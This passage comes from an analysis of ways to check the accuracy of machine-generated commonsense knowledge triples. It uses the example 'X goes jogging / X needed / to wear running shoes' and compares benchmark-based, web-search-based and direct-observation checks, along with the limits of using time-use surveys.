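One practical obstacle is that a survey measures frequencies, but a triple does not specify how often its inference holds. Suppose a time-use survey records 400 jogging trips and the inferred event happens on none of them. The true rate is then probably below 3/400, or 0.75%, which counts strongly against "often". But if the form accepts anything "sometimes true", someone could still defend the entry. The builder would have to choose a minimum frequency before looking at the data.

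Surveys also cover only common activities, so they could test an entry about jogging but not one about unloading an atomic bomb. Generators are probably most accurate about common activities, so a good survey result would overstate the accuracy of the whole collection.

### One triple under each check

*CAR* turns the entry "X goes jogging / X needed / to wear running shoes" into a training question about what X needed to do before jogging, with wearing running shoes as the correct answer. If training on such questions improves a model's benchmark score, the knowledge base as a whole was useful for training. But replacing this answer with "to be asleep" would change one question among hundreds of thousands, and the score would almost certainly stay the same.

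A web search for jogging and running shoes would return advice on choosing shoes and many pages from shops that sell them. A model would probably mark the triple true or plausible on that evidence. It might also find an article on barefoot running and mark the triple false, since X did not strictly need shoes. Either way, the result would depend on what people publish about jogging, and more of that comes from shoe sellers than from barefoot runners.

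A researcher could record behaviour by counting joggers in a park. If 190 of 200 wore running shoes, the share would be 95%, with a margin of error of three points. That would be direct evidence that the entry describes what joggers there typically do, whatever GPT-3, the critic or the raters would have predicted. It would not prove that the shoes are necessary, and the share might be lower in a country where fewer people can afford them. But the question on the original ATOMIC form was what X "typically" needs to do beforehand, and the count is the best of the three checks on that. It is also by far the slowest, since an afternoon's work would check only one of 6.46 million triples.
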